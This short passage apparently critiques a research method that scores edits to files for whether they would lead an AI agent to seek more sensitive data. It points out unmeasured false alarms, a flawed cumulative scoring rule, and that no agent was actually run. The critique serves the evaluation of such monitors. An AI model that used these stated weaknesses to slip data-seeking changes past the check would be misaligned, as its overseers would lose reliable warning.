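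The 91.2% probably overstates how well the method would work in practice. The researchers wrote the edited versions to be clearly better or worse, whereas most real edits have nothing to do with sensitive data. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the method would raise a false alarm. The researchers also suggest adding up the scores of successive edits to track a file over time, but step 2 gives a corrected typo the same length as a complete rewrite. The scores of an edit and its exact reversal should add up to zero, but they add up to $2b$.

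The method scores text, and nobody ran an agent with the files to see whether it sought more data. So a high score is a reason to run the agent on the same tasks with the old and new files.
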